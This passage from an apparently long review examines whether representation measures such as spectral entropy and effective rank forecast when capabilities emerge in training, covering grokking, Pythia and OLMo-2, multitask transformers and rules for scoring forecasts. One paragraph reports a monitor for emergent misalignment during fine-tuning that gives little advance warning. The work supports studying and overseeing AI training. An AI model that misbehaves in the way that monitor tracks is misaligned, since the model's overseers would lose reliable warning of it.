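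It is less clear whether a collapse is necessary for grokking. Khanh and colleagues say it is, because entropy fell in every transformer that grokked. They treat a normalised entropy of about 0.61 as the threshold. Consistent with this, two of their networks with blending and fixed weight size never reached it and never grokked. But they also write that blending prevents the entropy from falling below the threshold, and all ten networks in the first blending experiment grokked. Either the entropy of those networks reached the threshold later, so that blending only postponed the collapse, or they generalised without reaching it.

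The threshold can't be a strict requirement for grokking. It is the average entropy at the moment of grokking, so some baseline networks must have grokked slightly above it. A network can also solve the task with almost maximal entropy if it has a layer with one neuron for each possible sum, though training may rarely find such a solution. To test whether entropy has to fall, an experiment would need to hold it near its starting value for a whole run without making the task harder to learn.

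Blending delayed grokking, and the penalty on dimensionality made it happen much earlier in perceptrons. This makes it less likely that the link between representations and grokking is a coincidence, but in each experiment something other than entropy could account for the shift. Kazanskii's penalty also shortened the interval between collapse, a halving of effective dimensionality, and grokking by a factor of about a hundred. For the same perceptron learning addition, the interval was about 264,300 steps without the penalty and between 2,200 and 3,000 with it, depending on the target.

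## Language models and transformers learning many tasks

The grokking networks each learned a single table of arithmetic, so a change in entropy could signal only one ability. A language model learns grammar, facts and some reasoning in the same run and with the same weights. Its entropy may change because the model is about to gain a particular ability, or because of something that happens in every run, such as the increase in the learning rate at the start. Telling these causes apart requires checkpoints from throughout training. Two open families of language models provide them, Pythia from EleutherAI and OLMo-2 from AI2.

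### Collapse, expansion and contraction

Li and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, computed the effective rank of these models from covariance eigenvalues. Their models had between 160 million and 12 billion parameters, and their probe set was 15,000 passages of web text. The training loss fell almost steadily, but the effective rank went through three phases:

1. *Warm-up.* The rank collapsed while the training program was still raising the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. At this stage the models produced repetitive text that ignored the context.
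2. *Expansion*, which Li and colleagues call "entropy-seeking". The rank grew two- to threefold.
3. *Contraction*, or "compression-seeking". The rank fell again as the variance concentrated in the leading directions.

The representations of the larger OLMo-2 model, with 7 billion parameters, expanded and contracted again late in training, so the number of phases may depend on how long training lasts. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) reports the same drop, recovery and late decline in Pythia-1.4B, using a different measure of dimension.

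The initial collapse seems to depend on starting from random weights. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) compares two 28-layer models that learned to process time series. In the model that started from random weights, the effective rank collapsed in nearly every layer. The other model had already been trained on language, and its representations were compressed from the start. On time series, its average rank fell only moderately, and its middle layers gained rank. A monitor that relies on a sharp early collapse could therefore miss abilities that developers add to an existing model.

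### Short phrases and quiz questions

To connect the phases with behaviour, Li and colleagues measured how closely the Pythia models followed the wording of their training data. They compared each model with an *∞-gram model*, which has no neural network. It finds the longest run of preceding tokens that also occurs in the training data and predicts the next token from what followed that run there. The memorisation score is the rank correlation between the two models' probabilities on TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions. About 89% of the matching runs were five tokens or shorter, so the score mostly reflects short phrases. The score rose during the expansion, peaked near the end of that phase, and then levelled off or fell slightly.

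Accuracy rose at different times on two question-answering tests. On SciQ, which has four-option science questions, it rose throughout both the expansion and the contraction in rank. On TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, it rose suddenly at about the time the memorisation score levelled off, and most of the gain came during the contraction. Li and colleagues suggest that the models learn short phrases while the rank expands and learn to use longer context while it contracts.

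The TriviaQA result comes closest to a warning signal, because the rank starts to fall at about the time a new ability appears. But Li and colleagues report no lead time, and they didn't test whether the fall begins before the first gains in accuracy. If the scoring of TriviaQA gives no credit for partly correct answers, the metric could also make the ability seem to appear more suddenly than it does.

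They also correlated SciQ accuracy with effective rank across the checkpoints of each model. The correlations were all negative, from −0.62 in OLMo-2 1B to −0.89 in Pythia-6.9B, but the overall sign depends on how many checkpoints come from each phase, because accuracy also rose during the expansion, when the rank was rising. The p-values, down to about 3 in a billion, are also hard to interpret, since neighbouring checkpoints of one run are not independent observations.

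Another of their experiments shows how little the amount of variance in a direction reveals about its use. They removed the ten directions with the most variance from the representations, or kept only those ten, and tested the models on SciQ again:

| Model | All directions | Without the top ten | Only the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.838 | 0.849 | 0.225 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.896 | 0.893 | 0.202 |
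| OLMo-2 7B | 0.970 | 0.966 | 0.155 |

The models could answer the questions, on which guessing would score 0.25, without the ten leading directions. Li and colleagues conclude that a useful measure has to include the whole spectrum, as effective rank does. However, those ten directions account for the largest shares of the variance, so they strongly influence effective rank. A large change in the rank could therefore come from directions that a given ability doesn't need.

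### A toy model of the phases

Li and colleagues reproduced the phases in a model simple enough to analyse. The model maps each input x to a short list of d features, f = θx, and a matrix W converts these into one score for each of the |V| tokens in the vocabulary. Gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss trains both θ and W.

Let F be the table of features for all the training examples, with one row per example. Let A be the table of errors, which holds the predicted probability of each token for each example, minus 1 where the token is correct. With learning rate η, training changes F and W as follows:

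dF/dt = −η A Wᵀ  and  dW/dt = −η Fᵀ A

The analysis then takes three steps:

1. Under these equations, FᵀF and WWᵀ change at the same rate. If they are equal at the start, they stay equal, and F and W always have the same singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on.
2. Each singular value changes at a rate proportional to its own size, dσ_i/dt = η g_i σ_i. The factor g_i describes how strongly the remaining errors push the features along direction i.
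3. At the start, the most frequent token has the largest influence on g_i, because it contributes the most examples.

In simulations, the features of frequent tokens separated first. The representation then expanded, and predictions for these tokens became more confident. Finally, the rare tokens began to separate. The model had too few dimensions to represent them in their own directions, so it reused existing ones. The leading direction grew fastest, and the effective rank fell.

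Proportional growth alone would not lower the rank. If the two singular values are 2 and 1, the variances are in the ratio 4 to 1. Increasing both singular values by 50% gives 3 and 1.5, which leaves that ratio unchanged. The rank falls only if g is larger for the leading direction. That happened in the simulation, but it doesn't follow from the three steps.

The control experiments changed one ingredient at a time:

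| Toy model | Effective rank after warm-up |
|---|---|
| Unequal token frequencies, fewer dimensions than tokens | rises, then falls |
| Equal token frequencies | keeps rising |
| Three dimensions for four tokens | keeps rising |
| Squared error in place of cross-entropy | rises and soon levels off |

Three dimensions are enough for four tokens because adding the same amount to all four scores leaves the probabilities unchanged. In this model, then, contraction requires both unequal token frequencies and too few dimensions. Language models normally meet both conditions, since some words are far more common than others and the vocabulary is much larger than the layer width.

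The toy model is very simplified, with linear features and inputs arranged so that learning one example doesn't affect the features of another. Li and colleagues call this last assumption unrealistic. But if the explanation is roughly right, contraction is an ordinary consequence of learning rare tokens and would occur in almost any language model, whatever abilities it later gains.

Li and colleagues also suggest that contraction may help explain grokking, but their controls count against this. Contraction required some answers to be more common than others, and fewer dimensions than answers. The grokking transformers of Khanh and colleagues met neither condition. In the full table for addition modulo 97, every answer is equally common, and the transformers had 128 dimensions for those 97 answers. Their entropy still fell, so the fall must have another cause, perhaps weight decay, which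 the toy model doesn't include.

Since F and W share their singular values in the toy model, the effective rank of the output weights should follow that of the features. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) examines these weights in small OLMo models. Models with lower loss generally had a higher effective rank, but many poor models also had a high rank. Some models with 4 million parameters and low weight decay performed well with an extremely low rank. These comparisons are between different models rather than stages of one training run, so they don't contradict the three phases, but they do make it risky to judge a model's capability from its rank alone.

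### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

After the main training, developers usually train a language model further so that it follows instructions. Li and colleagues followed Tülu-3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, through three such stages:

| Stage | What the model trains on | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | instructions with example responses | rises |
| Direct preference optimisation | pairs of responses, one preferred to the other | rises |
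| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | its own answers, rewarded when a program can verify them | falls |

They link the rising rank to models fitting their training examples more closely. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B on one set of conversations and tested them on another. Checkpoints from later in pretraining had lower loss on conversations like those in the fine-tuning set, but their loss on the other set levelled off or rose slightly.

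They link the falling rank during reinforcement learning to a narrower range of answers. Their evidence is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. Suppose one model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, while another has a 2% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. The first model's pass@k is 50% for any k, while the second's is 28% with 16 attempts and 99% with 256. On problems from a mathematics competition, the model did better after reinforcement learning than before it when given 16 attempts, but worse when given 256. This is consistent with the model becoming more reliable on some problems while losing occasional successes on others.

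The effective rank therefore rose in some stages and fell in others, even though each stage improved performance on its own objective. The direction of change alone could not show whether the model was gaining an ability. The evidence on rank comes from a single sequence of stages in one model, and Li and colleagues describe their findings as "primarily correlational".

### Conklin's two phases

In a separate series of studies, Henry Conklin and his co-authors found a similar pattern using different measures. Conklin and Smith divided the training of their small transformers into two phases. In the medium-sized model trained on questions about films, training accuracy peaked by step 1,000, and the binned entropy of the representations then declined slowly for the rest of training. Accuracy on a harder test set, which put familiar words into new combinations, did not begin to rise until about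 10,000 steps after training accuracy had peaked.

Compression therefore began long before this form of generalisation, as it did in Kazanskii's perceptrons. But the normalised entropy was still close to its maximum at the end of training, and accuracy on the harder test averaged only 7.6% over ten seeds. The entropy also fell slowly over thousands of steps, so its decline doesn't indicate when the improvement will start. Among the ten runs, the models that generalised better also represented different pairs of adjacent words more distinctly (r = 0.65, p = 0.04), which is a modest result for so few runs.

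Binning every activation takes too much memory in a large model. Conklin (2025), in *Information Structure in Mappings*, his doctoral thesis, introduced a cheaper estimate called *soft entropy*:

1. Scale every representation to length 1, so that it becomes a point on a sphere.
2. Pick random points on the same sphere as anchors. He normally used 50.
3. For each representation, compute its cosine similarity to every anchor, multiply by 100, and convert the results into proportions that sum to 1 with the softmax function. An anchor with a similarity of 0.30 then gets 7.4 times the weight of one with 0.28.
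4. Average these proportions over all the representations and put the averages into Shannon's formula.

The estimates came close to the true values on samples from Gaussian distributions, whose entropy has an exact formula. Soft entropy still differs from spectral entropy because it depends only on each representation's direction from the origin, not its length. A shift in the average activation can therefore lower soft entropy, as it can lower an effective rank computed without centring.

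Conklin applied the estimate to Pythia-410M with five seeds. The representations compressed quickly, expanded, and compressed again late in training, much as Li and colleagues found with effective rank. BERT, an older kind of language model that learns to fill in missing words, did not show the late compression. Its entropy fluctuated slightly over 2 million steps across five seeds, with no overall decline. Its checkpoints are 20,000 steps apart, so the analysis could have missed an early collapse. BERT still learned a great deal about language, which suggests that learning does not generally require late compression.

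He also tested whether entropy before fine-tuning predicts performance afterwards, using 25 BERT models that differed only in their seeds. Overall entropy had almost no correlation with accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another (r = 0.04), and only a weak one with accuracy on classifying sentiment (r = −0.15, p = 0.09). The share of information about neighbouring words, which reflects what the representations encode rather than how spread out they are, correlated more strongly with accuracy on the first test (r = 0.41).

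The reported p-value for that correlation, below 0.001, is probably too small because the 125 scores come from only 25 original models. Conklin used five fine-tuned versions of each model that others had published. With 25 independent observations, a correlation of 0.41 would have a p-value of about 0.04.

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) used this estimator to revisit the information bottleneck in *Learning is Forgetting*. They scored how well a model compresses by dividing the information its representations carry about the following tokens by the information they carry about the preceding ones. Soft entropy works like a set of blurred bins, so these quantities, too, reflect clustering rather than a literal loss of information.

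OLMo-2 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters first gained information about the following tokens and then compressed. The 7-billion model began compressing roughly when its loss began to flatten. The 1-billion model completed the first phase but not the second, and its score fluctuated and slowly got worse. Yet Li and colleagues found contraction in this same model, and it answered 95% of SciQ questions correctly. Both results can be right because one measure is a ratio of two kinds of information and the other describes the spread of variance, so a model can compress by one and not the other.

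Across 47 finished models, a higher ratio correlated with better average scores on six benchmarks (r = 0.52). Conklin and colleagues suggest that developers could use the ratio to choose between checkpoints or decide when to stop training, but they haven't tested either use. A correlation between finished models also can't show when during training an ability will appear.

### Eight tasks in one transformer

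In a February 2026 preprint that addresses timing directly, Billa trained transformers of six sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on eight tasks at once. Each task had three levels of difficulty, giving 144 combinations of task, level and size. Unlike in grokking, the models had no fixed training set to memorise first, because the training program generated new problems as it went.

He counted a task as learned once accuracy stayed at 50% or more for three checkpoints in a row. By this standard the networks learned 142 of the 144 combinations. The smallest network never learned to multiply two two-digit numbers, and he stopped training the largest before it would have been likely to. The middle level of difficulty shows the general pattern:

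| Task | Step learned, 405K | Step learned, 7.4M | Step learned, 151M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy five digits | 700 | 400 | 400 |
| Reverse five digits | 700 | 400 | 400 |
| Compare two-digit numbers | 400 | 300 | 100 |
| Parity of six bits | 900 | 3,700 | 900 |
| Sort five digits | 1,100 | 900 | 500 |
| Add two-digit numbers | 5,700 | 3,900 | 2,600 |
| Remainder modulo 7, 11 or 13 | 6,500 | 5,000 | 3,500 |
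| Multiply a one-digit and a two-digit number | 6,900 | 4,700 | 3,400 |

Billa calls the last three tasks hard and the rest easy. A network could score about 50% on parity and comparison by always giving the same answer. Since 50% is also the threshold, the steps listed for these two tasks may not mark a real ability. The claim about precursors concerns the hard tasks, where guessing scores much lower.

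He then computed a separate effective rank for each task, this time from singular values. It fell sharply in the first 200 to 1,000 steps for every task at every size, and then recovered. Accuracy on the hard tasks reached 50% only after that. With three seeds, this order held in all 54 cases at the middle level.

The lowest point of the collapse was about 2 for remainders at every network size, but for multiplication it was higher in larger networks. Billa suggests that remainders need only two dimensions because numbers that wrap round fit on a circle. But the network reaches this minimum thousands of steps before it can do the task at the middle level, so the two dimensions can't yet hold a working solution. The solution Nanda and colleagues found also used ten dimensions, two for each of its five frequencies. A simpler possibility is that the activations share a large common component,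 which Billa doesn't mention removing by centring.

### Four other measures

Billa compared effective rank with four other measures on the eight hard combinations that the smallest network learned. Two describe how much the gradients vary, one between single examples and the other between batches. The third is the largest eigenvalue of the *Hessian*, which gives the steepest curvature of the loss. The fourth is the *local learning coefficient*, which estimates how complex the current solution is from how the loss changes under small random changes to the weights.

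| Measure | Changed before the task was learned | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank of representations | 8 of 8 | clear fall and recovery |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | 8 of 8 | large swings between checkpoints |
| Effective rank of gradients between batches | 8 of 8 | noisy |
| Effective rank of gradients between examples | 3 of 8 | usually too late |
| Local learning coefficient | no clear event | peaks near step 400, then declines |

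The effective rank of representations has the cleanest curve and takes only about a second to compute per checkpoint. But two of the other measures changed just as consistently before the network learned the hard tasks. The advantage of effective rank is that it is easier to read. The comparison covers only one network size.

### Can a probe find the answer earlier?

Billa also looked for signs that the representations contained the answers before the network could produce them. At each checkpoint he trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that predicts the next character of the correct answer from the final layer's activations. At the last checkpoint before each task counted as learned, the probes scored much higher than the networks. For two-digit addition in the smallest network, the probe got 75% of characters right, while the network got 43% of answers right.

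Billa notes that these two percentages measure different things. That difference can account for the whole gap. About 60% of sums of two two-digit numbers have three digits. If each digit is right 75% of the time and errors are independent, all three are right 42% of the time, so the network itself may have been getting about three-quarters of the characters right.

Parity has a similar problem. The answers are the words ODD and EVEN, which the network processes one letter at a time. If the probe is given the earlier letters of the correct answer, only the first letter is uncertain. Guessing the first letter and working out each later one from the correct letters before it would get six of seven letters right on average, or 86%. The probe scored 87% in the smallest network.

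Sorting provides better evidence. The probe got 98% of characters right when the smallest network sorted only 34% of lists correctly, and the length of the answers can't explain a gap that large. The activations probably did contain information that the network wasn't yet using. But sorting is one of the easy tasks, so this result doesn't help show that there is a long warning before the network learns the hard ones. A fairer comparison on the hard tasks would score the probe and the network on the same characters.

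### What coming first is worth

In the main results, the collapse comes before the network learns each hard task, but this order is weaker evidence of a connection than it seems. The effective rank reaches its minimum within the first 1,000 steps for every task, so anything the network learns later would follow the collapse even if the two were unrelated.

Other early events preceded the hard tasks as consistently as the collapse did. In all six networks, the learning rate finished its initial rise at step 1,000, and the network learned every hard task at the middle level at step 2,600 or later. Every network also learned to copy five digits within 700 steps. Neither event would be much use as a warning that a network will learn multiplication. Billa didn't vary the length of the initial rise, so it isn't clear whether the timing of the collapse depends on it.

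Whether the collapse comes before learning also depends on how learning is defined. Across all three levels, the collapse came first in all but one of the nine hard combinations at 25 million parameters, and in all but one at 85 million. The exceptions are probably products of two single digits, which these networks learned by steps 900 and 500, respectively. There are more exceptions if a task counts as learned when the average log-probability of the correct answer has moved halfway from its initial to its final value. By that standard, the collapse came first in every hard case in the smallest network, but in only 22% of them at 85 million parameters.

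Billa rejects the halfway standard because accuracy is still between 0 and 15% at that point. Rejecting it is reasonable for deciding whether a network can do a task, and some of the early improvement may come from learning that answers consist of digits. But a warning system could use the log-probability instead of the effective rank, since it takes little compute and, in the larger networks, had usually moved halfway before the effective rank reached its minimum.

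A more demanding test is whether the size of the collapse predicts which task a network will learn next. When one task was easy and the other hard, effective rank early in training correctly predicted which would be learned first about 93% of the time. When both were easy or both were hard, it did no better than chance. Billa had grouped the tasks by when the networks learned them, so a difference in rank between the arithmetic problems and the others is enough to produce the 93%. He concludes that effective rank indicates whether a network will learn an ability, but not the order in which it will learn several. Whether it indicates even that an ability will be learned is doubtful, because the representations for multiplication also collapsed in the smallest network, which never learned the hardest level of multiplication.

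Billa tried to interfere with the collapse by freezing one of the smallest network's two layers for the first 1,000 steps, but the results were inconclusive. Freezing the layer nearest the output delayed the learning of three-digit addition from step 19,500 to step 33,500, while freezing the other layer brought it forward to step 11,500. With another random seed, freezing either layer delayed learning. In the main results, a network of the same size learned three-digit addition at step 7,500 with nothing frozen, so differences between ordinary runs can be nearly as large as the effect of freezing a layer.

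### Logical deduction in Pythia

Billa then examined Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters. On seven sets of test prompts, including grammar, arithmetic and factual recall, the effective rank fell 50–90% by steps 32 to 256 and then partly recovered. No set showed a gap between this collapse and learning. He had expected no gap in the two larger models because he considers these tasks easy for them.

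To find a hard task, he screened seven more benchmarks and chose logical deduction, in which the model must work out the order of several objects from a list of clues. On these prompts, the effective rank of the 2.8-billion-parameter model reached its minimum at step 32 and recovered by step 1,000. Accuracy was 0% up to step 10,000, 24% at step 50,000 and 50% when training ended at step 143,000. From these results he derives an advance warning of about 49,000 steps.

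That figure appears to run from the recovery at step 1,000 to the checkpoint at step 50,000. By the 50% standard he used for the smaller networks, the model reached the threshold only at the end of training, so the gap would be about 142,000 steps. The benchmark also has versions with three, five and seven options, for which guessing would give 33%, 20% and 14%. A score of 24% may therefore show little ability, depending on the version.

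The contrast with the easy benchmarks is also hard to interpret. Billa generally dated learning on the Pythia benchmarks by log-probability, because accuracy isn't always well defined on them, but he used accuracy for logical deduction. In his own small networks, switching from accuracy to log-probability removed most of the gaps at larger sizes, so the use of different measures could explain some of the difference between easy and hard tasks in Pythia.

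The 410-million-parameter model's accuracy on logical deduction peaked at 28% at step 100,000 and then dropped to 4%, so it never learned the task reliably. Its effective rank on the same prompts also collapsed at step 32, to 6.8, compared with 7.8 in the larger model. Billa treats the similar minimum as evidence that researchers can study these changes in a small model instead of a large one. But if the collapse is nearly the same in a model that gains the ability and one that doesn't, a warning system based on it would have flagged both.

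The later part of the curve may be more useful. After recovering, the effective rank on the deduction prompts declined gradually through the rest of training, while accuracy in the larger model rose. This decline resembles the contraction that Li and colleagues found on general text. Billa doesn't test whether it starts earlier or goes further in models that learn the task, and one task and two models would provide little data for such a test.

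## Tests of internal signals as forecasts

Billa looked back over finished runs to establish that the collapse comes before learning, and most other researchers dated their signals the same way. Someone watching a run in progress doesn't know when or whether a capability will appear. A signal helps that person only if it supports a forecast that later events could prove wrong.

### How to score a forecast

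Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, a single-author preprint from July, sets out detailed rules for scoring such forecasts. In outline, a forecaster has to supply or report six things:

1. *The event.* The capability arrives when performance reaches a fixed level. Howe twice tried half of a run's own maximum instead, and both times outliers made the definition unusable. Nobody can apply that definition during a run anyway, because the maximum isn't known yet.
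2. *The alarm rule.* The forecaster fixes the quantity and its threshold before seeing the test runs, and the rule may raise one alarm per run.
3. *The lead time*, from the alarm to the event. An alarm after the event scores zero, and an event without an alarm is a miss.
4. *The false-alarm rate*, the share of runs without the capability in which the rule raises an alarm.
5. *Coverage.* If the forecast is a 90% interval, about 90% of events in new runs should fall inside it.
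6. *A baseline*, such as a threshold on the loss or a constant forecast that ignores the run altogether.

Lead times mean little without false-alarm rates, because a rule that raises an alarm at step 0 of every run never misses an event and has the longest possible lead. A high rank correlation between alarm times and event times also doesn't show that a rule gives advance warning. If a rule raises an alarm at the moment each capability appears, its alarms come in the same order as the events, so the correlation is 1 even though the lead time is zero.

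*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes a monitor that detects emergent misalignment but rarely gives advance warning of it. Emergent misalignment is bad behaviour that spreads well beyond the examples a model was fine-tuned on. The paper compares the step at which the monitor's predicted rate of such behaviour first passes 6% with the step at which the observed rate does. In the 24 runs where both rates passed 6%, the alarm came early in 4, at the same step in 16 and late in 4. The median lead was zero.

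Estimating a false-alarm rate takes many runs in which the capability never arrives. Suppose a rule raises no alarm in 10 such runs. A rule with a true false-alarm rate of 26% would do the same about 5% of the time, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. The result therefore rules out only rates above 26%, at the usual one-sided 95% confidence level.

| Failed runs, all without an alarm | Highest false-alarm rate not ruled out |
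|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 33 | 9% |
| 59 | 5% |

Even these limits assume that future failures will resemble the ones in the test.

The constant forecast can be hard to beat. *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* tracks how many hidden units share the same dominant pattern. An earlier version of the paper called this signal a causal precursor of grokking, but the new version withdraws that claim. In 8 of its 9 tasks, the gap between the signal and grokking varied more from seed to seed than the grokking step did. For multiplication modulo 113, the standard deviation was 1,124 steps for the gap and 289 for the grokking step. Waiting for the signal and adding the average gap would therefore have produced errors about four times as large as predicting the average grokking step before training began.

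### A power law for the time remaining

Truong and colleagues offer the most explicit forecast based on spectral entropy. Their formula converts the current normalised entropy H̃ into the number of steps left before grokking:

steps remaining = 245,000 × (H̃ − 0.609)^1.65

The constant 0.609 is the average entropy at the moment of grokking. The formula gives these forecasts:

| Normalised entropy | Steps remaining |
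|---|---|
| 0.78 | 13,300 |
| 0.70 | 4,700 |
| 0.65 | 1,300 |
| 0.62 | 140 |

The law was fitted to about 1,400 checkpoints from ten runs on addition modulo 97, and it explains 54% of the variance in the time remaining before grokking. The reported typical error is about 3,000 steps and the 95% prediction interval is ±6,000 steps, while the runs grok after 14,360 steps on average. A forecast of 7,000 more steps therefore has a 95% interval of 1,000 to 13,000.

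The paper also reports much smaller errors in the forecast grokking step, of 4.1% for one version of the fit and 3.2% when the law is fitted to nine runs and tested on the tenth. But these errors are measured one step before grokking happens. A rule that always predicts grokking at the next step would have no error at that point, though it would have been wrong at every earlier step.

The headline lead time of 12,370 steps has a different flaw. Truong and colleagues measure it from the first forecast within 20% of the true grokking step to grokking itself, but no one can identify that forecast until the network has grokked. Later forecasts also don't have to stay within 20%.

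A constant forecast can score well by this definition. In a separate set of five runs, Truong and colleagues give the grokking step of each. Suppose that the forecast for each run is the median of the other four:

| Actual grokking step | Constant forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 9,200 | 12,150 | 32% |
| 11,300 | 12,150 | 8% |
| 12,000 | 11,800 | 2% |
| 12,300 | 11,650 | 5% |
| 26,500 | 11,650 | 56% |

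Three of the five forecasts are already within 20% at the first step of training, so their "advance warning" is the length of the whole run, 11,900 steps on average. The power law's long lead probably has a similar cause. The networks start with an entropy of about 0.78, so the law first predicts 13,300 more steps for every seed, which is close to the average of the runs used to fit it.

The entropy does seem to improve the forecast later in training. A constant forecast stays the same during a slow run like the last one in the table, whereas the law predicts a later grokking step for as long as the entropy stays high. The gain is modest, though. The confidence interval for the average grokking step of the ten main runs, 12,140 to 17,100, implies that single runs typically differ from the average by about 4,000 steps, so a constant forecast would be off by about that much, compared with 3,000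 steps for the law. Truong and colleagues find that the entropy gap beats six other predictors, including the size of the weights and the speed at which entropy changes, but the six don't include the number of steps already elapsed, which is all that a constant forecast needs.

Their separate alarm rule, a drop of more than 0.05 in normalised entropy over a short window, went off before grokking in all ten runs on addition but in only five of ten on permutations of five objects. They attribute the misses to the window, which was long compared with the average of 4,380 steps these runs took to grok. The ten main runs can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate, because all of them grokked. The perceptron whose entropy fell to 0.15 without any generalisation would count as a false alarm. The formula gives no prediction for such a run, because it would require raising a negative number to the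 power 1.65.

### Forecasts from the network's outputs

Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, report false alarms and lead times together, as Howe recommends. Despite the title, their signal is not the spectral entropy of a representation. It comes from the log-probabilities that a small transformer gives to the correct answers:

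1. At each training step, record the log-probability of the correct answer for the same 100 training examples.
2. Summarise these 100 values by 19 percentiles, from the 5th to the 95th.
3. Within a window of training, fit a linear rule that predicts how the percentiles change from step to step. (The method, dynamic mode decomposition, comes from the study of fluid flow.)
4. Compute the *residual*, the share of the movement that the rule fails to reproduce.
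5. Raise an alarm if the residual is more than ten times the run's own baseline in two windows in a row.

The idea is that the outputs change in a simple way for most of training, and less simply when the network is reorganising itself. Wang and colleagues tested the alarm on modular addition with new seeds. Five of the runs grokked and 12 did not:

| Alarm rule | Grokking runs flagged | Other runs flagged | Median lead |
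|---|---|---|---|
| Residual above 5 times baseline, once | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 steps |
| Above 10 times baseline, two windows in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 steps |
| Above 20 times baseline, once | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | not given |

With the chosen rule, 10 of the 17 runs triggered an alarm. Of those 10, 4 (40%) grokked, compared with 29% of all 17 runs. The median lead time is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 142 to 2,426 steps. On another set of seeds, the same rule raised no alarms.

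The abstract leads with a more favorable figure, an AUROC of about 0.93. This is the probability that a randomly chosen grokking run gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen failure, and guessing would give 0.5. An AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, but a monitor has to use a single threshold. It also doesn't measure whether the score rose early enough to give a warning.

The comparison may have been easy because the weight-decay setting alone could have separated the runs that grokked from those that failed. The pool contained eight seeds at each of five settings, plus one extra run. Wang and colleagues left out one setting because its networks generalised too early to count as grokking. The test counts are consistent with every run at a weight decay of 1 grokking and every run at the other three settings failing. The total size of the weights, which weight decay controls,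 reached an AUROC of 0.98 on a related pool of 22 runs. The residual scored 0.41 on that pool, although Wang and colleagues caution that they computed this score differently from the 0.93.

When they fed hidden activations into the same procedure in place of the log-probabilities, it raised no alarm in any of four grokking runs. They attribute this to the method, which they designed for one number per example, rather than to the activations. Still, their most successful signal was computed from the model's outputs and required the correct answers.

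In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023), Tikeng Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues forecast grokking with even less access to the network. They look for oscillations in the learning curve during the first few epochs, using a Fourier transform, which separates a curve into slow and fast waves. They report that certain oscillations predict grokking much later in training. They attribute these oscillations to the network's escape from steep regions of high loss around local optima, and connect them with *slingshots*, periodic instabilities that other researchers had seen at the onset of grokking. The method takes little compute and gives a very early forecast, but it predicts whether a network will grok, not when. Because it uses no entropy, it is a baseline that any entropy-based forecast of grokking should beat.

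*From density matrices to phase transitions in deep learning* (Hennick and Corlouer, 2026) is closer to the entropy studies. It uses a spectrum to compute a version of heat capacity, a physical quantity that rises steeply at many phase transitions. According to Howe, the paper applies this measure to four kinds of transition in training but reports no lead times, false-alarm rates, calibration or comparison with a baseline. The signal may well precede the transitions, but without those figures we cannot tell how well it would warn of them.

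### A spectral probe that failed

Howe's experience with a spectral signal is a good reason to ask for such figures. The first half of his study uses 466 grokking runs, some training transformers on modular arithmetic and others training perceptrons on images of handwritten digits. In many of these runs he intervened to speed up or slow down generalisation, for example by holding the size of the weights fixed. The interventions changed the time to generalisation by up to a factor of 100.

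One of Howe's candidates was a *label-free spectral probe*, a quantity computed from a spectrum without using the correct answers. Spectral entropy would fit this description, but the paper doesn't define the quantity, so the probe may have measured something else. The probe first appeared to give 34,200 steps of warning, a figure that survived an initial validation. Howe then preregistered a confirmation test, which the probe failed. It raised false alarms in new runs that had learned the wrong structure and would never generalise. When he examined runs individually, he found that the probe had mostly been detecting his own interventions.

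This could produce a long apparent lead. Suppose an intervention changes the spectrum early in training and also makes the network generalise. A probe that responds to the intervention will then signal early in only the runs that later succeed, without detecting anything about the coming ability. It would signal just as early in a run where the intervention changed the spectrum but didn't help. The studies of entropy are open to the same error whenever they compare runs with different weight decay or different penalties.

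Other forecasts of grokking did better as long as the training recipe stayed the same. A forecaster that combined several measurements gave a median lead of 10,400 steps on new seeds, or 60% of the delay, with no false alarms in runs that had learned the wrong structure. Howe then fitted forecasters to ordinary runs and tested them on runs with interventions. The lead of a forecaster based on the size of the weights dropped to zero, and the combined forecaster also failed. The interventions disturbed the measurements that had kept the combined forecaster's false alarms down.

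A simpler signal, which Howe calls a content probe, still led by 4,400 to 16,400 steps after the training recipe changed, but it was prone to false alarms when failed runs looked like successful ones. When Howe also required the size of the weights to lie in a range known to allow generalisation, the lead was 12,400 steps. He took that range from earlier experiments and didn't fit it to the new data.

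No forecaster kept false alarms to 5% on the algorithmic tasks. Some networks trained on these tasks had formed the right internal structure but were prevented from using it, and they showed more signs of progress than successful networks showed before generalising. Most of the evidence about entropy and grokking comes from the same family of tasks.

### Forecasting induction

The second half of Howe's study concerns a particular skill, *induction*, which is the ability to continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dalloway" once, a model with this skill will predict "Dalloway" the next time it reads "Mrs". Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described the mechanism in 2022. It uses two attention heads in different layers:

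1. A *previous-token head* in an early layer attends to the token just before the current one. The representation of "Dalloway" then includes the information that "Mrs" came before it.
2. An *induction head* in a later layer reads the current token, "Mrs", and looks for earlier positions that carry the mark "preceded by Mrs". It finds "Dalloway" and raises its probability.

The second head can't work until the first one exists, so the first is a natural precursor. Howe measured how strongly each head in the first layer attended to the preceding token, and raised an alarm when any head's score reached 0.10. He counted induction as learned once the model's advantage on repeated sequences reached 2 nats at two evaluations in a row. An advantage of 2 nats makes the right token about 7.4 times as probable.

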